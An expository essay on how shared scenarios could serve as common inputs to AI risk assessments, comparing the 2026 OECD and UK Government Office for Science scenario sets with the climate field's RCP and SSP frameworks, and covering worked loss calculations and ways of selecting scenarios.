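# Shared scenarios as common inputs to AI risk assessments

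## What does it mean for AI risk assessments to share scenarios?

A shared scenario is a description of how AI might develop over a period of years, which several research teams use as a common assumption in their risk assessments so that others can compare and combine their findings. Risk assessment means identifying possible harms, analysing them and evaluating whether they call for action, a division that *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) takes from the international standard ISO 31000. AI risk assessments usually look several years ahead, so they depend on assumptions about how capable AI systems will be by then, who will have access to them and how well defences will hold. Teams that work separately can easily make different assumptions.

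Two public bodies issued scenarios for common use in 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four courses of AI progress for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, describes five, and the office wants every government department to use them as a shared baseline. Climate researchers have worked this way for much longer. For example, *A Wasserstein GAN-based climate scenario generator for risk management and insurance* (2026), a study of soil subsidence, takes two of that field's standard greenhouse-gas pathways as given.

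### Two studies that do not fit together

Suppose two teams study AI-enabled cyberattacks on one country's hospitals in 2030. (The teams and their figures are invented.) The first team assumes that AI will progress quickly and that by 2030 an AI system will be able to carry out by itself an intrusion that would take a skilled person a month. It estimates losses of $10 billion a year.

The second team estimates the benefit of a safeguard that requires AI developers to check a customer's identity before unlocking a model's full hacking abilities. The team assumes slow progress, in which AI systems write good phishing emails and routine code but still need a human to run an attack. It estimates losses of $2 billion a year without the safeguard and $1.2 billion with it, a reduction of $0.8 billion, or 40%.

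A health minister who reads both studies might want to know how much the safeguard would save if AI progress is fast. The minister could take 40% of the first team's $10 billion, which gives $4 billion, or carry over the $0.8 billion unchanged. These answers differ by a factor of five, and the studies support neither, because the safeguard's effect depends on how AI develops and neither team examined that effect under fast progress. Checks on commercial customers would achieve little if models that anyone can download are good enough for attackers, but a great deal if only a handful of commercial models have the dangerous abilities.

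Now let both teams redo their work under the same two scenarios.

| Losses per year, $ billion | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard (first team) | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| With the safeguard (second team) | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| Saving | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The minister's answer is $1 billion, a quarter of what the percentage method gave. The table also shows, as the original pair could not, that if the safeguard costs $0.9 billion a year to run, it pays for itself under fast progress but loses money under slow progress.

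For this to work, the teams have to share more than the words "slow progress". Two scenarios in the British set, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, both have AI capability at the lowest point of a five-point scale. But Slow Burn scores 4 for security, meaning defenders' tools generally keep pace with attackers', while Open Frontier scores 2, meaning they generally fall behind. Two teams could both assume slow progress, one using Slow Burn and the other Open Frontier, and estimate quite different hospital losses.

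### Two kinds of scenario, and some neighbours

Risk researchers and futures researchers use the word "scenario" for different things. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, defines a scenario as a combination of values for parameters such as the time until very powerful AI arrives and the difficulty of making it safe. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes building a scenario as laying out the causal steps that lead from a hazard to a harm. Both usages are reasonable, so separate names help avoid confusion.

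A *trajectory scenario* describes how AI capability and its context could develop over some years. Its users treat it as an assumption, not a prediction. In Progress Continues, one of the OECD's four scenarios, AI systems can by 2030 perform many professional tasks in digital environments that might take a human a month, but they still learn poorly on the job. "Slow" and "fast" in the hospital example are also trajectory scenarios, with very little detail. A *scenario set* is a handful of trajectory scenarios issued together.

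A *threat scenario* is a chain of events that leads to a particular harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine of these at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In one, moderately skilled attackers break into a small company's systems through a flaw in internet-facing software, encrypt its data, and demand one payment for the key and another for not revealing what they stole. The same threat scenario can run inside every trajectory scenario, with a different loss in each.

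A *forecast* differs from both because somebody asserts it. It gives a date or a probability, and events can prove it badly calibrated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a large expert survey whose median estimate for when machines will outperform humans at every task was 2047. The report also explains why decision-makers make so little use of such numbers. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows almost nothing about whether a given action would change that chance. The report suggests asking conditional questions about what would happen under a particular investment or diplomatic course, which brings forecasting much closer to scenario work.

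Emergency planners also use the term *reasonable worst case* for the most severe version of an event that is still plausible enough to prepare for. For the hospitals, it might be AI-written ransomware that closes the emergency departments of three hospital groups in the same week. A planner would leave out the version in which every hospital in the country fails at once. Because planners choose the case for its severity, its loss will normally be well above the average and does not belong in a table like the one above.

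A *downstream study* is any study that takes a scenario set as its input. Both hospital studies become downstream studies once they adopt the common pair. SaferAI's cyber work comes close, since it estimates losses at two levels of AI capability, one equal to the best systems of October 2025 and one at which AI reliably solves every task in the two hacking benchmarks it uses. If a trajectory scenario stated which benchmark tasks AI systems could solve in 2030, the same risk models could estimate the resulting losses.

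### Impact, risk and mitigation

Downstream studies do one of three jobs, and the results fit together only if readers know which job each study did.

An impact study works out what would happen if the scenario came true. It might find that by 2030 hospitals hand most of their scheduling to AI agents, or that demand for junior programmers falls by a third. The findings need not be harms. For slow and diffuse changes, an impact study may be the most anyone can offer. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method behind the SaferAI cyber work. It does not claim that the method applies to harms that cascade over time, and it names labour-market disruption as a case the method may not cover.

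A risk study estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Write s for a trajectory scenario and L(s) for the expected loss in that scenario: the average over everything that might happen within it, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability. For a cyberattack, Murray and colleagues build the figure in their cyber report from four factors:

L = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

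The first hospital team could have reached its figures by multiplying four factors. Under slow progress, 200 groups make 50 attempts each, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success does $2 million in damage, for a total of $2 billion. Under fast progress, 250 groups make 100 attempts each, one in five succeeds, and the damage per success stays the same, for a total of $10 billion. The loss grows fivefold even though no single factor more than doubles. SaferAI's results are somewhat similar, in that no one factor accounted for most of the added risk across its nine models.

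Each factor is uncertain, so the SaferAI team asked experts for ranges and drew many random samples from them. This produces a spread of possible losses, and L(s) is only its mean. The spread can be very lopsided. In the ransomware case, when human experts supplied the ranges, a few enormous losses pulled the mean above at least three quarters of the samples. Two scenarios with the same L(s) can therefore pose different problems, one with steady moderate losses and the other with a small chance of ruin.

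A mitigation study estimates what a measure changes. If m is the measure and L(s,m) the expected loss in scenario s with the measure in place, then

benefit of m in s = L(s) − L(s,m)

which is how the bottom row of the hospital table came about. The formula looks trivial, but most current practice does not supply the numbers for it. AI companies' safety frameworks generally work by thresholds: if a model shows a certain dangerous capability, the company applies a certain set of protections. Murray and colleagues object that under this arrangement nobody measures the risk itself, so nobody can know how far the protections reduce it. In the notation, a company measures something about s and chooses an m, and both values of L stay blank.

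The subtraction depends on two conditions. First, the scenario must not already contain the measure. If "fast progress" included identity checks, the second team would be comparing the checks with themselves and would find a benefit of zero. The Government Office for Science leaves all British government policy out of its scenarios so that departments can test policies against them. Second, introducing m must leave s unchanged. That is a fair assumption for a hospital, but much less so for a government or a leading AI developer that can change the course of AI.

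The minister may also want a single figure for the overall risk, R. That takes a weighted sum over the scenarios:

R = Σ P(s) L(s)

where P(s) is the probability of scenario s. If fast progress has a probability of one in four, hospital losses come to 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = $4 billion a year. If it is an even bet, they come to $6 billion. The studies cannot choose between those figures, and often the scenario set cannot either. The OECD paper assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, and the Government Office for Science puts them outside the scope of its work. Whether that is a defect is a matter of dispute. The British set has an additional obstacle, since the sum makes sense only if the scenarios exclude one another and together cover every possibility. The office says outright that its five do not exclude one another and that the real future could mix them or pass from one to the next,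 so five percentages pinned to the five scenarios would not give a proper R.

Sometimes a decision needs much less than a full set of probabilities. If p is the probability of fast progress, the expected saving from the safeguard is 0.8 + 0.2p billion dollars, which exceeds its $0.9 billion cost when p is above one half. So the minister only has to judge whether fast progress is more likely than slow, and anyone who objects to the decision knows which judgment to dispute.

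### Who does what

Sharing a set of scenarios involves four roles. A *producer* writes the set, and a *distributor* gets it to users in a form they can use. A *study team* works out what each scenario implies for its subject, and a *decision-maker* acts on the results. In the notation, the producer supplies s and the study team supplies L(s) and L(s,m). The decision-maker supplies the costs, the goals and the appetite for risk, so two officials who accept identical forecasts can still decide differently, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

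One organization may fill more than one role. Britain's Government Office for Science produced its set of scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It also distributes the set through briefings, workshops and guidance. Policy teams in government departments then ask what each scenario would mean for their area.

The OECD's scenarios contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence on AI risks by a large international group of experts, according to the OECD's web page for *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The Safety Report's writing team also influenced the scenarios, and Hobbs and colleagues thank the team for discussions and input. This exchange probably improved the scenarios, but it also means that readers should not count agreement between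 the two documents as two independent opinions.

### What sharing can and cannot buy

The most immediate benefit of sharing scenarios is that risk assessments become easier to compare. When two studies that use the same scenarios disagree, the reader can rule out different assumptions about the future as the cause and look at their data or methods. Results from separate teams can also be combined into an answer that neither team could give alone, as the hospital table shows.

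Sharing scenarios saves scarce labour, though not all of it. More than 70 experts helped with the first British set, in 2023, and having every department repeat that work would be wasteful. But each study team then has to run its analysis once per scenario, which can take more work than a single run under one convenient assumption. For example, SaferAI's ransomware case alone had ten risk factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after discussion. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

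Risk assessments can share an assumption about AI capability and still reach very different conclusions. SaferAI also had a language model play five simulated experts and estimate the same ransomware case at the same two capability levels. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance that each step of the attack would succeed were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiplied through the risk model, and the humans' estimates of the added risk were higher, in some comparisons by more than a factor of ten. SaferAI calls its figures illustrative and advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

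Sharing scenarios also doesn't make them correct. Suppose that AI develops in some third way, in which attackers switch to models that no identity check can reach. The safeguard would then save nothing, but this would not show up in the hospital table, even though its two studies agree perfectly. The two official scenario sets of 2026 also differ on the least progress they allow for. In the OECD's lowest scenario, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in October 2025, when evidence collection ended. In the British set, even the lowest capability score means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. Only a team that works from the OECD set will therefore estimate losses in a world where progress has stopped.

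## How did climate research supply the same scenarios to many parallel studies?

Climate researchers have worked from common scenarios since 1990. For about the first two decades, they worked in sequence, and each group had to wait for the one before it. Energy and economic modellers wrote stories about population, economic growth and technology, and calculated the greenhouse-gas emissions that would follow. Climate modellers used those emissions to project temperature and rainfall, which impact researchers then used to study harvests, rivers or health.

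The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, coordinated this work itself. Its scenarios of 2000, usually called SRES after the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, took four years to develop, according to IPCC (2005). In November 2003 the panel decided against new baseline scenarios for its fourth assessment report, because researchers would need too long to adopt them and publish results. The fourth report therefore used the same scenarios as the third.

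Revisions were slow too. When the economic modellers changed a scenario, the climate modellers had to repeat their expensive simulations, even though the change seldom made a detectable difference to the simulated climate. *Towards New Scenarios for Analysis of Emissions*, the IPCC's report of a 2007 expert meeting, gave this as one of its main arguments for a new arrangement.

### Starting from the middle

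In April 2006 the IPCC handed scenario development to the research community, though it still convened the researchers. More than 130 people met in Noordwijkerhout, the Netherlands, in September 2007 to discuss a new plan. *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment* (Moss, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) later presented the plan in *Nature*. Under this plan, climate modellers and socioeconomic modellers start at the same time, from a common set of pathways for the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere.

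Climate modellers need to know about greenhouse gases, air pollutants and land use, but can mostly ignore how many people there are and how rich they are. This is because the climate responds to *radiative forcing*, the extra energy that the Earth takes up compared with pre-industrial times, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). Greenhouse gases raise it, and some air pollutants lower it. Quite different societies can end up with the same forcing. For example, *A guide to Representative Concentration Pathways*, from the Norwegian climate research institute CICERO, points out that a larger share of renewable energy can offset a larger population.

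The plan allowed 12 months to prepare the pathways, 24 months for parallel work, 18 months to join the results and another 12 for publication. During the parallel phase, climate modellers would run the pathways through their models while socioeconomic modellers wrote entirely new scenarios, whose emissions would not exactly match any of the pathways. To avoid new climate simulations for each of these, the planners proposed a shortcut called *pattern scaling*:

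local change in the new scenario ≈ local change in the simulated pathway × (global warming in the new scenario ÷ global warming in the simulated pathway)

A simple climate model, which needs little computing time, estimates the global warming for the new scenario. As an invented example, suppose a full simulation warms the world by 3°C and reduces summer rain in a river basin by 12%. If the simple model gives 2°C for a new scenario, the estimated reduction for the basin is two-thirds as large, or 8%. According to the IPCC report, this is an approximation that works better for some variables than for others.

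### Choosing four pathways out of 324 scenarios

The organisers took the common pathways from published scenarios so that climate modellers could begin early. The IPCC's fourth assessment had counted 324 scenarios, but only 37 covered all the main components of radiative forcing. The modelling community identified 20 candidates in the literature that met its criteria.

The IPCC had asked for a set of pathways compatible with the full range of the literature. Most of the other requirements came from climate modellers' needs. The set had to be small because simulations take a lot of computing time, and the organisers wanted an even number because people tend to treat the middle scenario of three or five as the best estimate. The pathways also had to be far enough apart for their effects to stand out from the climate's natural variability. Other models had to be able to reproduce each level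 of forcing, to avoid spending years of computing time on a pathway that resulted from one team's error.

Each candidate scenario needed a peer-reviewed publication, data on every relevant gas, pollutant and type of land use up to 2100, and a model that represented the carbon cycle and atmospheric chemistry. The authors also had to deliver finished data by autumn 2008. Not all of them confirmed that they would take part, so the choice depended partly on who was willing to do the work.

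The result was four *Representative Concentration Pathways* (RCPs), each from a different modelling team. "Representative" means each pathway stands for a larger group of published scenarios with similar forcing.

| Pathway | Forcing, W/m² | Greenhouse gases, parts per million of CO2-equivalent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | above 8.5 in 2100 and rising | above about 1,370 | Austria |
| RCP6 | about 6, stable after 2100 | about 850 | Japan |
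| RCP4.5 | about 4.5, stable after 2100 | about 650 | United States |
| RCP2.6 | peaks near 3, then declines to 2.6 in 2100 | peaks at about 490 | Netherlands |

The third column follows from the second by a simple formula:

concentration = 278 × e^(forcing ÷ 5.325)

With a forcing of 4.5, for example, this gives 647, which the organisers rounded to 650.

The lowest pathway was the hardest to choose. Officials at the 2007 meeting wanted the lowest one in the literature, but no other model of the same class had reproduced it. The organisers chose it on the condition that a panel of modellers found it sound, and kept a slightly higher pathway from the same Dutch team as a backup. The lowest one was eventually used.

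Each of the four RCPs came with its own team's assumptions about population, growth and technology, which nobody had coordinated. Comparing RCP8.5 with RCP4.5 therefore doesn't show how one society would differ with and without climate policy. The IPCC report warns users not to mix the social assumptions behind one pathway with those behind another.

### Five societies and a matrix

The socioeconomic modellers filled this gap with five *Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (SSPs). Each SSP has a written story and projections of population, economic output, urbanisation and education. The designers placed the SSPs along two axes, based on how hard it would be for each society to cut its emissions (challenges to mitigation) and to cope with a changed climate (challenges to adaptation).

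| | Adaptation is easier | Adaptation is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation is harder | SSP5 | SSP3 |
| Mitigation is easier | SSP1 | SSP4 |

Among the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), SSP1 describes a world that develops sustainably, and SSP2 is a middle case. In SSP3, nationalism and regional conflict push countries towards domestic concerns and trade barriers, which leaves them less able to cut emissions and to adapt to climate change. SSP5 has fast growth and rapid technological progress.

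All five SSPs leave out climate policy and damage from climate change, and the RCPs do not specify which society produced the gases. *Achievements and needs for the climate change scenario framework* (O'Neill, Carter and colleagues, 2020) describes both as incomplete by design, since a study completes them by choosing one of each. The possible choices form a matrix, with the SSPs along one side and the levels of forcing along the other. A researcher can hold the climate fixed and change the society, or the reverse.

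The matrix needs a third part to explain how a society that would reach a high level of forcing without climate policy could reach a lower one. This part, called *shared policy assumptions*, is a separate description of climate policy that researchers add to an SSP to lower its emissions. *A perspective on the next generation of Earth system model scenarios* (Meinshausen, Schleussner and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea to Elmar Kriegler and his co-authors, who published it in 2014. Because the policy stays outside the baseline, a team can compare SSP3 with and without a carbon tax, as the second hospital team did with identity checks. A similar policy layer could be useful for AI scenarios.

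Some cells of the matrix are probably empty. O'Neill and colleagues report that several models could reach the forcing of RCP8.5 only under SSP5, and that no policy that modellers tried brought SSP3 down to 2.6.

Both halves were also late. The planners expected the RCPs in 2008 and the new socioeconomic scenarios, the SSPs, in 2010. The RCPs came out in 2011 and the SSPs in 2017, though parts of the SSPs were available several years earlier. Climate modellers still got the head start they wanted, in time for the IPCC's fifth assessment, whose first part appeared in 2013, but researchers who needed both halves had to wait much longer.

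### From an emissions file to a harvest

Suppose that a team wants to estimate wheat yields in some region in the 2050s under RCP4.5. (The wheat study is an invented example, but the steps before it follow the real procedure.)

The pathway starts at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Modellers there simulate energy use and farming in a world with fairly ambitious climate policy and a lot of new forest, where CO2 emissions rise slightly until about 2040 and then fall. They pass a dataset of emissions and land use up to 2100 to other specialists, who adjust the figures to join up with the historical record, map them onto a global grid of squares about 60 kilometres wide, and calculate the resulting concentrations.

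Climate modellers receive the concentrations, pollutants and land-use maps, run them through several climate models, and pass on the simulated temperature, rainfall and humidity. The plan for the RCPs called for a resolution of about two degrees, or roughly 220 kilometres at the equator, which is too coarse to represent a single wheat field.

The next group therefore estimates local detail, a step called downscaling, and corrects the models' known errors. In the simplest correction, if a model simulates the region's recent past as 1°C warmer than thermometers recorded, the researchers subtract 1°C from its projections for the region. The wheat team then feeds the corrected local weather into a crop model.

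The team also needs an SSP. The crop model gives tonnes per hectare, but whether a poor harvest leads to hunger depends on how many people live there and what they can afford. The team can run the same weather with SSP1 and SSP3 to see how much of the harm depends on social conditions. A flood team can feed the same rainfall into a river model. A government can read the two teams' results together even if the teams never coordinated, because both describe the same simulated climate.

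The newest round, which Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, keeps the same order of steps. They ask the emissions modellers to leave out all damage from climate change, because if the modellers had already lowered farm output to account for heat, the wheat team would lower it a second time.

### Who used it, and what went wrong

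O'Neill and colleagues counted more than 1,380 analyses that had used the SSPs by 2020, of which more than 700 combined them with RCPs. Over 890 of the analyses used the population projections, over 780 used the economic output projections, and more than 580 drew on the stories, but only about 60 used the education projections. More than half dealt with impacts, adaptation or vulnerability, the research that the old sequence had delayed.

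These numbers measure adoption, and a popular scenario can still be a poor one. Several people who wrote the review helped build the framework. But some of the studies produced results that would have been hard to get without the matrix. In one study, the number of people exposed to several climate risks at once roughly doubled between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, and doubled again at 3°C. Among people vulnerable to poverty, exposure was 8 to 32 times greater under SSP3 than under SSP1. For that group, at least, the kind of society seems to affect exposure more than a degree or so of warming does.

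The review also lists many shortcomings. Few studies that combine climate and society examine resilience, meaning the ability to recover from losses. Many assume some adaptation without explaining how a society achieves it. Rare but severe weather gets too little attention. Researchers who adapt the SSPs to a region or city each use their own method, so their results are hard to compare, even though shared scenarios are meant to make results comparable. Biodiversity researchers found too little in the SSPs about the relationship between people and nature, so they began to develop their own framework.

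Many studies also used combinations of SSP and RCP that are unlikely according to the models. This may be harmless when a study uses only a scenario's population figure or projects only a few years ahead, but the paper calls for more care in other cases.

Researchers also used the scenarios unevenly, even though the set offered a wide range of futures. SSP2 accounted for 30% of the studies and RCP8.5 for 29%. The organisers had chosen an even number of RCPs so that nobody could favour the middle one, but there are five SSPs, and the middle one, SSP2, became the default. Meinshausen and colleagues note that SSP2 underlies more than 90% of the 1,202 scenarios with a climate assessment in the database for the IPCC's sixth report on mitigation.

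### The 2026 design

Climate-modelling centres run common experiments through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Its sixth round ran from the first emissions data in 2015 to the last climate simulations in 2020. By then, the first five years of the projections had already passed, and impact researchers had yet to begin their part. Their results reached the IPCC's sixth assessment only to a limited extent. The sixth round also tied each emissions pathway to a particular SSP again, which partly undid the separation that the RCPs had introduced between the two.

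The design for the seventh round has seven scenarios, which take their names from their emissions:

- High, in which governments roll back climate policy and emissions go as high as the designers find plausible.
- High-to-Low, which follows a similar course until mid-century and then reaches net-zero CO2 by 2100.
- Medium, which extends the policies in force in 2025.
- Medium-to-Low, in which stronger policy arrives late and CO2 reaches net zero around 2100.
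- Low, which is likely to keep warming below 2°C.
- Very Low, which stays as close to 1.5°C as the designers think possible and returns below it by 2100.
- Low-to-Negative, which overshoots 1.5°C by more and then removes large amounts of CO2 from the air.

Preliminary estimates put warming in 2100 between about 1.5°C and almost 3.5°C. The upper end is lower than in the previous round because Van Vuuren and colleagues no longer consider that round's highest emissions plausible, a judgment that follows a long dispute. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

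The Medium scenario includes the climate policies that governments have begun to implement, but not pledges without measures to back them up. An SSP baseline, by contrast, includes no climate policy. Later studies can measure the effect of new policies against the Medium scenario.

The largest technical change is in the input to the climate models. In earlier rounds, every model used the same fixed path of CO2 concentrations. Now, models that can do so start from emissions and calculate how much of the CO2 stays in the air. This depends on how much carbon land and sea absorb as the climate changes, and models disagree about it. Fixed concentrations hid that disagreement, so the new results will probably spread more widely and better reflect the uncertainty. Emissions-driven runs also make better use of the newest models' ability to simulate forests and other land-based ways to remove CO2.

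One drawback of the change is that a model's simulated CO2 can drift from the observed record, even for past years. Another is that some models cannot calculate the carbon cycle and will still use concentrations, so their results will probably cover too narrow a range. The designers therefore ask groups whose models can calculate it to run the Medium scenario with both emissions and concentrations, which will show how much of the spread comes from the carbon cycle. For now, all models still use prescribed concentrations for methane, nitrous oxide and the other long-lived gases.

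Any shared scenario has this problem, because the study teams can no longer disagree about whatever the producer fixes. If an AI scenario fixes what AI systems can do in 2030, no study that uses it can reflect doubts about how much capability a given amount of computing power will produce. If it fixes only the computing power, each team has to estimate the capability, and their estimates will differ.

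### Which of these conditions does AI have?

Climate researchers defined their shared scenarios by radiative forcing, measured in watts per square metre, a unit that means the same thing in every climate model. The IPCC report set a tolerance of 5% around the RCPs' approximate forcing levels, so a modeller can check whether a new scenario fits one of them. AI capability has no comparable unit, and no formula converts the British five-point scale into the OECD's descriptions of tasks or SaferAI's hacking benchmarks.

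Forcing also summarises most of what a climate modeller needs to know about society. The exceptions are air pollutants and land use, whose effects depend on where they occur, and even there Van Vuuren and colleagues find that climate models do not yet agree on a clear regional pattern. AI capability is a much poorer summary, because Slow Burn and Open Frontier share a capability score but could lead to quite different hospital losses. So AI researchers can't easily split the work into a technical half and a social half and combine them later. This seems to be the most serious obstacle to copying the parallel process, because better organisation would not remove it.

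Climate research can also tolerate delays because climate change is slow. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect their emissions scenarios to stay fairly close together until 2030, and most of the century will remain when the climate simulations finish. Both official AI scenario sets of 2026 extend only to 2030, so a five-year delay, as in the sixth CMIP round, would use up the whole period they cover. AI scenarios need to reach their users much faster and probably need frequent revision, as when Britain replaced its 2023 set after three years.

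Institutions are the easiest of the conditions to build. CMIP organises the climate simulations, and the groups that model emissions have had their own consortium since 2006. The research institute IIASA and ICONICS, an international committee for the SSP-RCP framework, took on much of the remaining coordination, and IIASA (2020) announced plans for a scenarios forum every two years. In 2008, the chairs of the RCP effort had warned that no institution was in place to help the different disciplines communicate, and that success was "by no means assured". AI has some equivalents, including two public producers of scenarios and an international report that reviews the evidence. It does not seem to have a counterpart to CMIP, where research teams agree in advance to run the same scenarios.

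Climate researchers also had a strong practical reason to agree on scenarios. Large climate models take so much computing power that modelling centres can run only a few scenarios, and Meinshausen and colleagues observe that any scenario left out of those runs gets little attention. An impact researcher who wants detailed climate data has to use what the centres have simulated. AI risk studies don't have this constraint because they mostly need experts' time, and a team that dislikes the official scenarios can write its own with little extra work.

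## How is a small set of AI scenarios selected?

Climate researchers picked their four pathways from 324 published scenarios. AI researchers have no comparable collection, so anyone producing a scenario set usually has to create the candidates first. A common method is to list the factors that matter, generate every combination of their possible values, and then narrow these to a manageable number.

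### From 32 combinations to five

Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) selected a small set of AI scenarios in 2023, and its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes the steps. The team began with 27 uncertain factors, such as the supply of computing power and the level of global conflict. It grouped them into five *critical uncertainties*, factors that are both important to the outcome and hard to predict. These were capability, access to AI systems, safety, the extent of use, and geopolitics.

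For each axis, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At one end of the access axis, for example, large technology companies own most of the advanced systems and control who can use them. At the other end, start-ups and open-source developers play a much larger part. Two ends on each of five axes give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team called this simplification "unrealistically binary" and used it only to reduce the number of options, then restored the detail when writing the stories.

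Next, the team compared the outcomes and removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these to help identify a final five that were diverse and interesting enough.

Besides filtering for consistency, the team deliberately left out any future that was largely benign, because the scenarios contain no new British government policy and most of the experts thought policy would be needed to keep the risks under control. The team also worked quickly, because the results had to feed into the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. The five scenarios are therefore not a balanced sample of the 32, and the number that turn out badly is not evidence of how AI is likely to turn out.

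### How a consistency check works

The pairwise check comes from *morphological analysis*, a method for problems with many factors that are hard to quantify. Analysts choose the factors and list a few possible values for each. They then check whether each pair of values from different factors could hold in the same future. If a pair could not, they rule out every combination that contains it.

Judging such pairs is easier than judging whole combinations. People can form a view on whether AI could be both unsafe and widely used, but they will struggle to judge five conditions at once. With five two-ended axes, the method saves no labour, because there are 40 pairs and only 32 combinations. It does save labour on bigger problems, since six axes with five values each have 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs.

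A few judgements can eliminate most of the combinations. Each struck pair fixes two of the five axes and removes 2³ = 8 of the 32 combinations, and four well-chosen strikes are enough to reduce the 32 to 13. The account of the 2023 exercise gives the totals but not the individual strikes, so an outsider can't tell which judgement removed which future.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, explains its exclusions in more detail. For *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, it started with 25 factors and kept nine that mattered to decisions and were as causally independent as possible. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. CFG turned each of the nine factors into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For "automated AI research", the question is whether AI agents could speed up the whole process of AI research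 and development at least threefold. The nine questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers.

The team then checked pairs and triplets, and it gives four examples of what it struck out:

- The United States and China escalate an AI race although nobody has automated AI research.
- Nobody has automated AI research, and nobody has a method that reliably keeps very capable AI systems to their developers' goals.
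- One developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and no international agreement exists.
- Powerful models are free to download, but nobody misuses them on a large scale.

These four exclusions alone remove 302 of the 512 combinations and leave 210.

The reasons for these exclusions are quite different. The triplet is nearly contradictory, since an American company that leads everyone by a year also leads China by a year (though this argument doesn't apply if the front-runner is Chinese). Any two of its three conditions can hold together, so checking only pairs would miss the conflict. The exclusion of an arms race without automated research rests on a judgement about how governments behave. CFG says explicitly that it dropped harmless downloadable models to keep the number of scenarios manageable and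 because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because such models are unlikely.

Taken literally, the exclusion about developers' goals means that in every remaining future without automated research, somebody has solved the problem of keeping AI aligned with its developers' goals. The team meant only that the problem is less pressing in those futures. Plausibility alone therefore doesn't determine which combinations pass a check like this, and the share that passes can't be used to estimate probability. The team sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups of similar futures and wrote scenarios from those groups.

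A consistency check also doesn't show whether events could lead to the future in question. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) object in *Polyscene* that morphological analysis returns an end state without the sequence of events before it. In their example, an oil cartel could impose an embargo and could later split, but it could not keep the embargo in force once divided. Their software builds futures event by event, discards sequences that break such rules, and returns one scenario for each distinct outcome it can reach within a set number of events.

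The team tested the software on conflicts among six countries. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of wars. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, the software returned eight scenarios. Three wars broke out among these countries over the next five years, and each is the final event in one of the scenarios. In a similar test on the Suez Canal, the software's scenarios included the 2021 blockage and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024. The team published these results in 2026, so hindsight may have helped it write the rules. Neither test was about AI, where it would probably be harder to agree on what can cause what.

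### What the 2026 update selected afresh

The 2026 set from the Government Office for Science uses six critical uncertainties, because the office separated the effect of AI on jobs from the extent of its use. With two extremes for each uncertainty, there would be 64 possible combinations. The report describes how the office narrowed 32 combinations to 13 and then to five in 2023, but it doesn't describe a new elimination or vote for the 2026 set.

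The office rewrote the evidence behind each uncertainty, redefined the axes as five-point scales and wrote new narratives for all five scenarios, using workshops and peer review to test them. Four of the scenarios are based on those of 2023. The office added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, which softens the earlier rule against favourable futures. It replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, whose themes the office merged into Take-Off.

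Some of the old scenarios changed substantially. Open Frontier scores 1 for capability, down from its predecessor's 3, and Take-Off scores 1 for safety, down from its predecessor's 4. The update is closer to a revision of five existing scenarios than to a fresh selection, which is reasonable when speed matters. But revising scenarios one at a time can leave unintended gaps in the set.

### One axis instead of six

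For the OECD, Hobbs and colleagues used one main axis, the rate of progress in AI capability, rather than combining several factors. They divided it into four classes, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts, extrapolated trends and used standard foresight techniques such as horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change. They treated computing power, investment, regulation and public opinion as reasons why progress might be faster or slower, not as separate axes.

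The paper then argues for and against the plausibility of each class. Progress might stall if larger models stop bringing large gains, much as the speed of passenger aircraft levelled off at about 500 knots after 1960. But past trends suggest researchers will find at least some better algorithms by 2030. The paper concludes that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the four classes.

Classes along a single axis are ordered, barely overlap and together cover almost everything except a decline in capability. A reader could therefore assign them at least rough probabilities, which isn't possible with the five British scenarios. But classes based on capability alone would not separate Slow Burn from Open Frontier.

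The four main scenarios also assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. To loosen this assumption, the paper adds two variants to each class. In some, such as Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI, progress continues but is uneven. The variants stay close to their original scenarios. Each variant of Progress Stalls, for example, differs from it by one point on one of the OECD's nine capability indicators.

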